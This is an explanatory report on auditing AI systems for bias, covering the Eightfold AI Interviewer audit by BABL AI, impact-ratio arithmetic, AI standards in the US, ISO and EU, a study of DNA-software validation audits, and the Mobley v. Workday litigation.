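# Auditing AI systems for bias: missing standards and precedents, and what auditability and replicability can achieve

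## What an AI audit is, and the argument that it reduces bias

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, so that others can hold someone to account for the result. A bias audit checks whether the system works differently for different groups, such as women and men. Employers now use AI to screen job applicants, welfare agencies to score claims and police forces to recognise faces, and lawmakers have turned to audits to keep such systems in check. AI auditors have borrowed much of their procedure from financial auditing, but they do not yet have its settled rules. ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, was already complaining about this in 2018.

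One current example of an audited AI system is AI Interviewer, a product from the recruitment software company Eightfold AI. One large language model (LLM) interviews the candidate by voice, and another scores the transcript. Hiring managers see only the overall score. In *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026), the company reports that an outside firm audited the product under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, and adds, "It passed."

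A passed audit can show less than a reader might think. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) shows a PASS for Eightfold in each of three sections (disparate impact, governance and risk assessment), but Eightfold ran the bias tests itself, and BABL, the outside firm, checked them. The gender figures come from real interviews with 1,250 men and 395 women, whose results were nearly identical. Another 1,235 candidates, 43% of the total, had no recorded gender and were left out of the calculation. Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it had an LLM play the candidates, using twelve personas such as "anxious" and "evasive" and names meant to suggest an ethnic group. A group's result could also fall below the usual warning threshold without causing a fail, because BABL's criteria asked only for a justification.

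So "passed" means roughly that Eightfold tested its product in the form BABL asks for and could show who in the company is responsible for the risk. That has some value, but it isn't a finding that the tool is fair. BABL states outright that it did not certify the model as "bias-free", and Eightfold, to its credit, repeats this on its own page. Other vendors have been less careful. HiringBranch, which sells skills assessments, announced in 2025 that its BABL audit "confirms" it can hire people "without introducing bias into the process".

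### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds a named target and the aim of accountability. Together, these definitions give an audit five elements: a target, a criterion, evidence, independence and a report. The Eightfold case can be checked against each of them.

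An audit must examine a concrete target. Here the target was AI Interviewer with its default questions and scoring rubric, applied to the job descriptions most common among Eightfold's clients. An employer who rewrites the rubric is using an untested version.

A criterion is the stated requirement or threshold against which the auditor judges the evidence. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who all work or worked at BABL, argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that criteria should be precise enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each. BABL applied eleven criteria to AI Interviewer and wrote them itself, noting that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms.

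An auditor can get access to a system and test it, which is called direct assessment, or check the results of the company's own tests, which is called indirect verification. In an indirect verification, the auditor checks the results through documents and interviews, and perhaps by watching the company rerun a calculation. BABL uses this method. Lam and colleagues defend it because it costs less and because auditors who run their own tests are less independent, since they end up judging their own work. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. That protection probably matters more to an applicant, because a company that designs the test also chooses which jobs, data and settings to include. The auditor can question those choices but has to start from them.

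Definitions of auditor independence vary in strictness. Birhane and colleagues require only that the assessors be operationally separate from the engineers, even if both work for the same company. Lam and colleagues require either no contract with the audited company or strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. They also want the audit report to be public and to include a verdict on each criterion, an overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. BABL's published Eightfold report includes all three.

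An audit differs from a benchmark, an impact assessment and a certificate. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Its scores can be compared across systems, but it doesn't require anyone to decide what score is good enough or to answer for a poor one. For much the same reason, the survey by Birhane and colleagues excluded papers that measured fairness in the abstract, with no link to accountability. An impact assessment forecasts who might be harmed and how. The organisation usually writes it about itself, and it produces an open-ended list of risks, whereas an audit ends in a determination. A certificate states that a system met some requirement. An auditor may issue one at the end of an audit, as BABL does, but the certificate alone gives the conclusion without the evidence.

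### Who does the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes three kinds of audit by who carries them out. A first-party audit is done by an organisation on itself. The survey's example is Amazon's internal review of an experimental hiring algorithm, which showed discrimination against women and led Amazon to drop the tool. A second-party audit is done by a contractor or business partner. A third-party audit is done by an outsider with no contractual or business tie to the organisation. The survey's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of a score that US courts used to predict reoffending, which found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

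Sources define these labels differently. For ISO, a second party is someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, and an independent certification firm is a third party even though its client pays it. The current edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) keeps the same three categories. BABL's work for Eightfold is therefore third-party in ISO's terms but second-party in those of *Who Audits the Auditors?*. Lam and colleagues would call it external, while Birhane and colleagues would call it internal because they count any auditor with a contract as internal.

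The screening firm pymetrics paid for a study of its own software, and several of its employees were co-authors. When it marketed the result as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter. The stricter usage, in which a paid contractor is a second party, is more useful for bias audits because it makes clear that the company paid the auditor.

### Auditability, transparency and getting the same result twice

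Auditability, transparency and replicability are separate properties, though advocates of auditing often ask for all three as if they came together. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes auditability as a capacity that depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and that a system can have whether or not it is transparent or explainable. The terms for repetition, including replicability, are also distinct from one another.

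| Property | Meaning | How it can exist without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | An outsider can obtain the evidence needed to judge the system | A vendor publishes nothing, but gives an auditor full logs of a tool whose scores vary from run to run |
| Transparency | Disclosure of information about a system, to the public or to a limited group | A company publishes how its model works and keeps no record of the decisions it made |
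| Determinism | The same system given the same input returns the same output | A sealed tool gives a CV the same score every time, and no outsider may look inside |
| Reproducibility | The same data and code give a second analyst the same result | A colleague reruns a confidential analysis and gets the same figure, which then fails to hold for next year's applicants |
| Replicability | Broadly, someone can obtain a decision or finding again; narrowly, a finding recurs on new data | Two newspapers send in separate batches of test applications and find the same gap, with no access to the code |

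None of these definitions contains the word bias. Whether the properties nonetheless lead to less of it is the thing to be argued for.

### What counts as bias

In the statistical sense, bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats members of different groups, or in the errors it makes about them. For example, a tool that takes half a point off every woman's score is biased. Noise is unsystematic variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases, such as when a tool gives one CV a 3.1 in the morning and a 3.9 in the afternoon for no reason, regardless of whose CV it is.

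Lawyers also distinguish between unequal treatment and unequal effect. Unequal treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Unequal effect means that a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others, which can be unlawful in the United States under the doctrine of disparate impact. For example, a screening tool that has no data on applicants' sex but marks down career breaks may apply the same rule to everyone and still reject more mothers than fathers.

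Unequal treatment and unequal effect call for different tests. To look for unequal treatment, researchers have long sent out pairs of testers who match in everything except, say, ethnicity, and recorded how landlords or employers responded to each. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how algorithm audits grew out of these studies. Testing for unequal effect requires looking at the outcomes for real applicants, who may also differ in schooling, work history or manner of speaking.

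The race results for AI Interviewer come from simulated interviews in which the only demographic signal was a name. This makes the exercise closer to a matched-pair test for unequal treatment than to a test for disparate impact, the heading under which BABL presents the results. It could detect a scorer that reacts to names, but because no real people were interviewed, it could hardly detect one that undervalues how some group answers questions.

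### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Most bias audits of hiring tools consist mainly of calculating an impact ratio for each group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

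Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a measured gap large enough to call for scrutiny. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, which would count as evidence of adverse impact.

This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not establish whether an employer broke the law. The arithmetic also gives reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The ratio ignores sample size. It is 0.8 whenever 50% of one group and 40% of the other are selected. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time on the usual statistical test, but with 10,000 in each, chance is not a plausible explanation. The ratio also compares selection rates rather than rejection rates.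 If a tool advances 99 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.81, which is above the threshold, even though the tool rejected 20 women and only one man.

Some tools score candidates without selecting any, so auditors use a scoring rate in place of the selection rate. New York's definition, which BABL AI reproduces in its glossary, counts the members of a group who score above the median of the whole sample. Eightfold's figures count those who score at or above it. This small difference matters because about 73% of all 2,880 real candidates scored at or above the median. No more than half of any sample can score above its median, so more than a fifth of the candidates must have scored exactly the median. Counting these ties as successes raises every group's rate and, if the ties are spread evenly, also moves the ratios between groups closer to 1. The women's ratio of 0.990 might be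 just as good under the stricter count, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that auditing reduces bias is intuitive. If outsiders can examine AI systems and the results are repeatable, unfair systems will be found and improved. HiringBranch made a version of this argument in its press release, saying that regular analyses of this kind help AI companies find ways to make their tools fairer. The argument needs five premises.

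1. There is a criterion to judge by. Without one, an auditor can describe a system but cannot fail it, and a loose criterion may be worse than none. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard, whose drafters had wanted audits to set limits on the software's use wherever it failed. None of the five set such limits, in part because the standard asked laboratories only to "address" or "consider" various matters. The danger is audit washing, the use of a weak audit to make a system look accountable.

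2. The test detects the bias that exists. In Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), which covers a different product, the gender figures pool 23.8 million assessments and leave out some 75 million records of unknown gender. Pooling can hide things: Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million real applications and found adverse impact in particular jobs that washed out in the combined data.

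3. The result can be obtained again. If it can't, neither a clean result nor a bad one is much of a guide to what the next applicant will meet. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms from July 2026, includes identical CVs that the same algorithm scored differently on different attempts.

4. The auditor sees enough and is free to report. An auditor may lack access to the system, or may have full access under a contract that forbids publication. Lam and colleagues write that most audits of algorithms go unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements with the client.

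5. A finding leads to repair. Kun breaks accountability down into the power to demand information, to discuss it and to impose a sanction, and then adds a step that writers on the subject usually leave out, which is that somebody changes the system. Birhane and colleagues found that only some AI audits lead to the accountability their makers were after.

The claim fails if any one of these premises is false. Even a perfect test doesn't help an applicant if the vendor can suppress the result, and a vendor eager to make repairs can't fix what the test missed. A company that expects an audit may also fix problems beforehand, but only those it expects the auditor to measure, and only if it expects a bad result to have consequences for it. This effect therefore depends on the company believing the same premises.

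The properties that advocates ask for do not provide everything an audit needs to reduce bias. Replicability concerns whether a result can be reproduced, while auditability and transparency concern what the auditor can see. None of them provides a sound criterion, a test that finds the bias, or a reason to fix it.

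## Frameworks and standards an auditor can measure against

ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that IT auditors had no mature framework for auditing AI, no AI-specific standards or regulations, and virtually no widely adopted precedents. It said they could adapt COBIT, ISACA's framework for governing IT, and should focus on "controls and governance, not algorithms". ISACA argued that auditors had already coped with cloud computing without inspecting every network protocol.

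That is reasonable advice for checking whether a company is well governed. It works less well for bias, because a hiring tool's unfairness shows in which candidates it advances, and a governance review doesn't cover those outcomes. ISACA did suggest one question about the decisions themselves, whether a decision seems "appropriate, given the decision inputs and use case". Two auditors could disagree about that for almost any CV, and neither could prove the other wrong.

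About half of ISACA's complaint is now out of date. The EU has the AI Act, New York City has Local Law 144, and standards bodies have published several documents on AI, some specifically about bias. Auditors still lack an agreed rule for deciding when a difference between groups is too large.

For the 2022 paper *Who Audits the Auditors?*, researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. "There are literally no standards," said the head of internal audit at a social media company. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted the law to require audits, but they split 47% to 53% on whether it should also define what an audit is. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, expected disingenuous firms to rush into the market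 if the law left audits undefined. Cathy O'Neil, who ran the audit firm ORCAA, worried that lawmakers would choose too narrow a definition. The sample was small and mostly American, and the survey predates most of the documents discussed below.

### What a financial auditor has

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules, which define how the company must count revenue, debt and other items. Separate auditing rules cover how much evidence the auditor must gather and how to word the opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for poor work.

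A financial auditor vouches for a company's accounts, and investors use them to judge whether the company is any good. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a firm with more debts than assets may be insolvent without having failed its audit. A bias auditor following the same approach would vouch for a tool's impact ratio and leave readers to decide whether the ratio was acceptable. Most people who call for bias audits also want someone to be able to say that a tool is unfair.

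It helps to sort the available documents by what they contain. A process standard lists what an organisation must do, such as assess risks and keep records. A test method explains how to measure something, so that two testers get comparable figures. A pass mark defines which results are good enough. With car brakes, a process standard would require the manufacturer to test them and file the results, a test method would fix the speed and the road surface, and a pass mark would set the longest permitted stopping distance. Without a pass mark, a manufacturer could meet every requirement and still sell a car with inadequate brakes.

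AI auditors have many process standards, some test methods and hardly any pass marks. The four-fifths rule comes closest to a pass mark for bias, but it is a rule of thumb and covers only employment decisions in the United States.

### The American and international documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists desired outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). One outcome is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. An auditor can therefore use the framework to check whether a company evaluated its system for bias, but not to judge whether the amount of bias it found is acceptable.

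ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. Companies can be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify them, so it does a little of what auditing rules do in finance, but only for audits of the management system.

An organisation can be certified under 42001 and still have a biased product. Shea Brown, founder of BABL AI, the firm that audited Eightfold, writes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that an organisation can have excellent documentation and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, and that a management system audit "will not catch that".

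Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks CVs. It has a fairness policy, a manager responsible for it and a risk register that lists gender bias. It accepts any impact ratio above 0.7. In its quarterly tests, the tool advances 50% of men and 36% of women, a ratio of 0.72. Staff file the result, and senior managers review and approve it. The certification auditor confirms that the policy exists, that staff ran the test on time and that managers saw the result. The company keeps its certificate, although the tool advances 14 fewer of every 100 women who apply than it would at the men's rate.

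The certificate still has some value. Without a management system, the company might never have calculated the 0.72, and a regulator who investigates will at least have records to examine.

IEEE 7003-2024, from the engineers' association IEEE, is also a process standard and deals specifically with bias. Developers work out whom their system may affect, check whether the data represent those people and record their decisions in a "bias profile". An auditor can use the standard to show that developers skipped a step, for example by never checking whether older applicants appeared in the training data. It does not set a maximum gap between groups.

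An auditor can find test methods in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, first published in 2021. Its European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), describes ways to measure and assess bias from data collection through to use. A technical report provides information, not requirements, so a company can neither comply with it nor breach it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers how to treat unwanted bias in models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. *Standardised bias?* notes that this document is also not a full standard, because it is a technical specification.

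A catalogue of measures also doesn't establish which one to use. Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, told the researchers in 2022 that a system cannot be fair by every measure at once, so someone has to decide on ethical grounds which measure suits the case. An auditor can use these documents to check that a company calculated its chosen measure correctly, but the company still makes the choice and has an incentive to prefer a measure on which it does well.

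### The European standards

A European standard could have much more legal weight. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write these at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

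The work has run late, and in October 2025 the two organisations adopted a shortcut, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft does well at the enquiry stage, when national members and others comment on it, they can publish it without a formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that critics say this weakens the principle of consensus, and that the fast-tracked drafts include those on datasets and bias. A flaw that someone points out during the enquiry can therefore survive into the first edition, which companies will build their procedures around.

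EN 18286, on quality management, is the furthest along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that voting closed on 11 June 2026 and gives 4 August as the publication date. It still lists the standard as unpublished and not harmonised. The 2025 draft treats quality as compliance with the AI Act. Its table of contents includes a clause on environmental sustainability but none on bias. An annex explains how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning optional.

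Two other drafts went out for enquiry in May 2026. One, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had been with the European Commission since December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The other, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging. An auditor can't assess fairness from logs alone, but needs them to reconstruct what a tool did to last year's applicants.

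prEN 18283, on managing bias, is the most important document here. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, dates the start of work to November 2024 and the current draft to November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices, and it is meant to contain requirements. The abstract includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final text relies heavily on that phrase, a company could reduce its obligations by writing a narrower specification. The abstract adds "in the context of the AI Act", which presumably limits how far a company could do this.

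The drafters have more time than they expected because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Stand-alone systems such as hiring tools now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. An auditor who examines a European hiring tool today therefore has neither a finished European bias standard nor a high-risk duty in force to measure it against.

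| Document | Kind and status in December 2026 | What an auditor can conclude about bias |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary process framework, published | The organisation evaluated bias and documented the results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process standard, published, open to certification | The organisation has a working system for managing AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Rules for certification bodies, published | Nothing directly; it concerns the certifier |
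| IEEE 7003 | Process standard, published | The developers looked for bias methodically |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Description of test methods, published | The company calculated a recognised measure correctly |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Technical specification on treating bias, published | The developers used recognised techniques to reduce bias |
| EN 18286 | Process standard, vote closed, publication planned for August 2026 | The provider has a quality system for its AI Act duties |
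| prEN 18283 | European bias standard, draft | Nothing yet that carries legal weight |

### An audit standard that changed nothing

A finished standard can also fall short, as Jin and colleagues found with DNA-matching software. The software compares a crime-scene sample, often a mixture of several people's DNA, with a suspect's profile. It returns a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. The analyst must supply some inputs, including an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the mixture. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 US laboratories use it and that it has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

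Before a laboratory uses such a program on real cases, it must run its own validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. A national standard, ASB 018, has covered these studies since 2020. In two federal cases, judges excluded DNA results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. In another, the judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

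The researchers collected five STRmix validation reports from four laboratories, totalling more than 280 pages. They turned every "shall" in the standard into a question and, where the wording was ambiguous, chose the reading most favourable to the laboratory. Read this way, all five reports passed, even without the limits on use that the standard's drafters had wanted. The researchers then compared the rest of each report with the drafters' apparent aims.

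The laboratories' tests differed greatly. Two laboratories entered the true number of people in each mixture, which an analyst on a real case doesn't know, so their tests couldn't detect problems caused by wrong estimates. The New York medical examiner's office used analysts' estimates in its 2021 study, and they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Some of those errors caused the software to miss people who had contributed.

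The laboratories also rarely said in advance what would count as a bad result. The standard defines validation as a check against "predetermined specifications" but does not require laboratories to write any. Maryland's state police found false-negative rates of up to 16% and false-positive rates of up to 1.3%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". An earlier New York report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution". To test whether repeated runs gave similar answers, Maryland used a single four-person sample, while New York had used eight samples of different sizes. Both were acceptable because the standard requires only "sufficient" studies.

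Part of the problem is that the drafters put accuracy and the analyst's inputs in separate requirements. A laboratory can address accuracy and evaluate the inputs without measuring how an analyst's mistake affects accuracy. A hiring standard could fail in the same way if it required vendors to address accuracy and, separately, to consider applicants' accents. A vendor could comply without checking whether the tool scores people with certain accents less accurately.

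The study has limitations. The researchers deliberately chose a generous reading, and an accreditation body might be stricter. The five reports come from a population of perhaps a hundred, and two of the researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others are older than the standard. Their age weakens the study as evidence of how laboratories respond to a standard, but it also shows how little this standard requires, because those laboratories could have complied without changing anything they did.

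### How sure the auditor is, and how much the report discloses

Auditors can also apply the same criterion with very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling every audit with how much confidence it deserves. The proposal is for companies that build the most capable AI systems and covers safety and security risks, such as misuse for cyberattacks or the theft of a model. It does not cover discrimination in hiring, but audits for that could also be graded by their evidence.

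| Assurance level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to one system and some internal information | Obvious failures, glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access, internal records, staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
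| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment | Very elaborate deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become practical within months and said levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Even at level 1, auditors run their own tests, which BABL did not do for Eightfold. The prices are far beyond what most hiring vendors would pay, though testing one CV screener should be much cheaper than testing a frontier developer.

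The levels don't set a pass mark either. A level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a tool's impact ratio is 0.72, but someone would still have to decide whether that ratio is acceptable.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the system changes enough to undermine them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models and found that none stated when its results would go out of date. Only three gave any details of how the evaluators were chosen, what conflicts of interest they had or what contract they worked under. Seven described the evaluators' access and resources.

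Many of these reports came from developers, and none was a bias audit, so the figures can't show how open bias auditors are. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the testing. Their review of 21 governance frameworks is more useful here because it includes NIST's. Eight of the 21 included disclosure about matters such as conflicts of interest, and only two included disclosure of the auditor's access and resources. NIST's framework did well on every item except access. That omission is serious for bias audits, because readers who don't know whether the auditor tested the tool or read the vendor's spreadsheet can't tell how far to trust the result.

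### Who should write the missing criteria

Manheim and colleagues argue for a permanent AI audit standards board. They say AI systems change so quickly that a standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year, and that with a growing number of competing standards, nobody can tell which ones are obsolete. Accountants dealt with a similar problem by setting up a permanent body, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when a new kind of transaction appears. An AI board would issue similar guidance to auditors as AI systems change, with companies, regulators and the public all taking part.

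Manheim and colleagues are also wary of numerical limits on bias. If compliance costs money, companies have a reason to allow as much bias as the law permits. If the law required an impact ratio of at least 0.8, a vendor whose tool now has a ratio of 0.95 might let it slide to 0.81. This worry is fair, but the same limit would force a vendor at 0.6 to improve, and they offer no data on which effect would be larger. For applicants facing the worst tools, a limit is probably better than none, even if companies do only the minimum.

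Brown objects to rebuilding what already exists in ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use to give assurance about things other than financial accounts. It covers the auditor's independence, the evidence and the form of the conclusion, and it requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In Brown's example, an auditor can check the claim that a system's selection rates are balanced within a stated tolerance, but not the claim that the system is fair. He says the field lacks the criteria. He also admits that ISAE 3000 needs further guidance for AI, for instance on how many outputs an auditor should sample when a system's answers vary from run to run.

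His main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000, and auditors handled procedural questions well. But they found almost no criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, and each audit firm made up its own.

Brown sells audits under ISAE 3000, so he has an interest in its becoming the norm, but he is probably right that nobody needs to reinvent the rules on independence and evidence. Still, the platform audits support the case for a board, because common criteria did not appear even though those audits had a legal mandate, rich clients and the world's largest accounting firms. And when no established criteria exist, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to judge whether criteria written for that audit are suitable, even if the auditor wrote them, as BABL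 did for Eightfold. A body that doesn't depend on vendors for its income would be better placed to write the criteria.

However, a board would not automatically be independent. Manheim and colleagues want industry to take part, and they leave the board's funding and structure to negotiations that would include AI companies. Jin and colleagues warn that standards designed to suit their users can end up endorsing whatever those users already do. For DNA software, they recommend bringing in defence lawyers, who have a professional reason to look for weaknesses. The equivalent for hiring tools would be lawyers who represent rejected applicants.

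O'Neil feared in 2022 that an early definition of an audit would be too narrow and then become hard to change. Europe's decision to publish first and deal with comments later makes this a real risk. Jin and colleagues suggest that a standard can be strict without prescribing a method. It can let an organisation choose its own measure and threshold, as long as the organisation has to commit to a threshold that its system could fail to meet.

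The CV vendor with the impact ratio of 0.72, which had set a threshold of 0.7 and met it, would also have to publish the threshold before running the test. The vendor would still choose the threshold, but clients, applicants and regulators could object to it.

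## Precedents from courts and regulators

Courts could supply some of the criteria that standards bodies have left out by deciding how large a gap between groups is too large, or how much weight to give a company's own tests. US courts have not yet done this for AI hiring tools. *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, is the case that employment lawyers watch most closely, but its rulings so far concern who can sue whom and which documents they can see. Other courts, some of them European, have gone further on the related question of whether people can find out how a system judged them.

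### What counts as a precedent

Companies and campaigners cite many kinds of legal event as precedents, and the weight of these events varies a lot.

| Event | What it settles | Weight in the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgment | Whether the defendant broke the law | Binds the parties; an appeal court's reasoning also binds the courts below it |
| Ruling that lets a case proceed | Whether the claim would be valid if the allegations were true | May persuade other judges on the law; establishes no facts |
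| Settlement | What the parties will pay or change | None for anyone else, and usually no admission of fault |
| Regulator's order | What one company must do | Binds that company; shows others what the regulator expects for now |
| Government legal opinion | How officials will read the law | Binds officials, not courts; a later administration can withdraw it |

Two well-known American cases from 2023 ended in agreements, so no court ruled on the allegations in either. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, settled a claim that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company, which hires online tutors, paid $365,000. In the other case, the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years,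 alleging that Rite Aid had never properly tested the system's accuracy and that false matches were more common in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order shows that a regulator may treat a failure to test as a fault in itself.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Workday answered that it only sells software and that its customers do the hiring.

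In July 2024, Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco who has the case *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of the employers that used its software (Lin, 2024). Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and an employer can't escape liability by handing its hiring to somebody else. If employers have let Workday's software decide who gets through, as Mobley alleges, Workday can be liable alongside them. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted employers to use its tools to discriminate. The remaining claims were about unequal effect, which most bias audits also try to measure.

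Lin did not extend the agency theory to cases where Workday's software merely applies criteria that the employer chose. Similarly, nobody would hold a spreadsheet's maker responsible if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and ignored everyone above a cutoff. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, concludes that employers should be able to show which AI features they turned on and why. Auditors need the same records to know whether they are testing the version that an employer uses.

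*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The group covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to deny people notice.

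To grant this certification, a judge asks only whether the applicants suing Workday have plausibly alleged that a common policy affected them all. Its only effect is that others receive notice and may opt in. It is not a finding against Workday, though news reports sometimes treat it as one. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, the company can ask the judge to examine the question more closely and break up the group.

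Lin also left open what counts as a recommendation. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, labels an applicant's fit with a job as strong, good, fair or low. She thought a "low" could amount to a denied recommendation and told the parties to work out the rest. Auditors must also decide which labels count as recommendations, and their choice can change the result even when the scores stay the same. Suppose the tool rates 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones "strong". If only "strong" counts, the impact ratio is 0.9. If "good" also counts and the shares become 60% and 42%, the ratio is 0.7.

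### The 2026 rulings

In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can sue over a practice's unequal effect on older people. Workday had argued that Congress once considered saying so explicitly but did not. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing sums up the order's importance as "not much, carry on", since applicants had been bringing such claims for years. Workday asked to appeal immediately. Lin refused in July, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running list of developments in the case.

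The March order also dismissed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because applicants from other states had not shown a connection with California. On 22 June Lin let those claims proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The applicants now alleged that Workday designs, maintains and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and she considered that connection enough. She also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination.

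This may be the most useful ruling in the case for applicants outside California. If other judges follow it, an applicant rejected in Ohio could use California law against a vendor that runs its software from San Francisco, regardless of changes in federal law.

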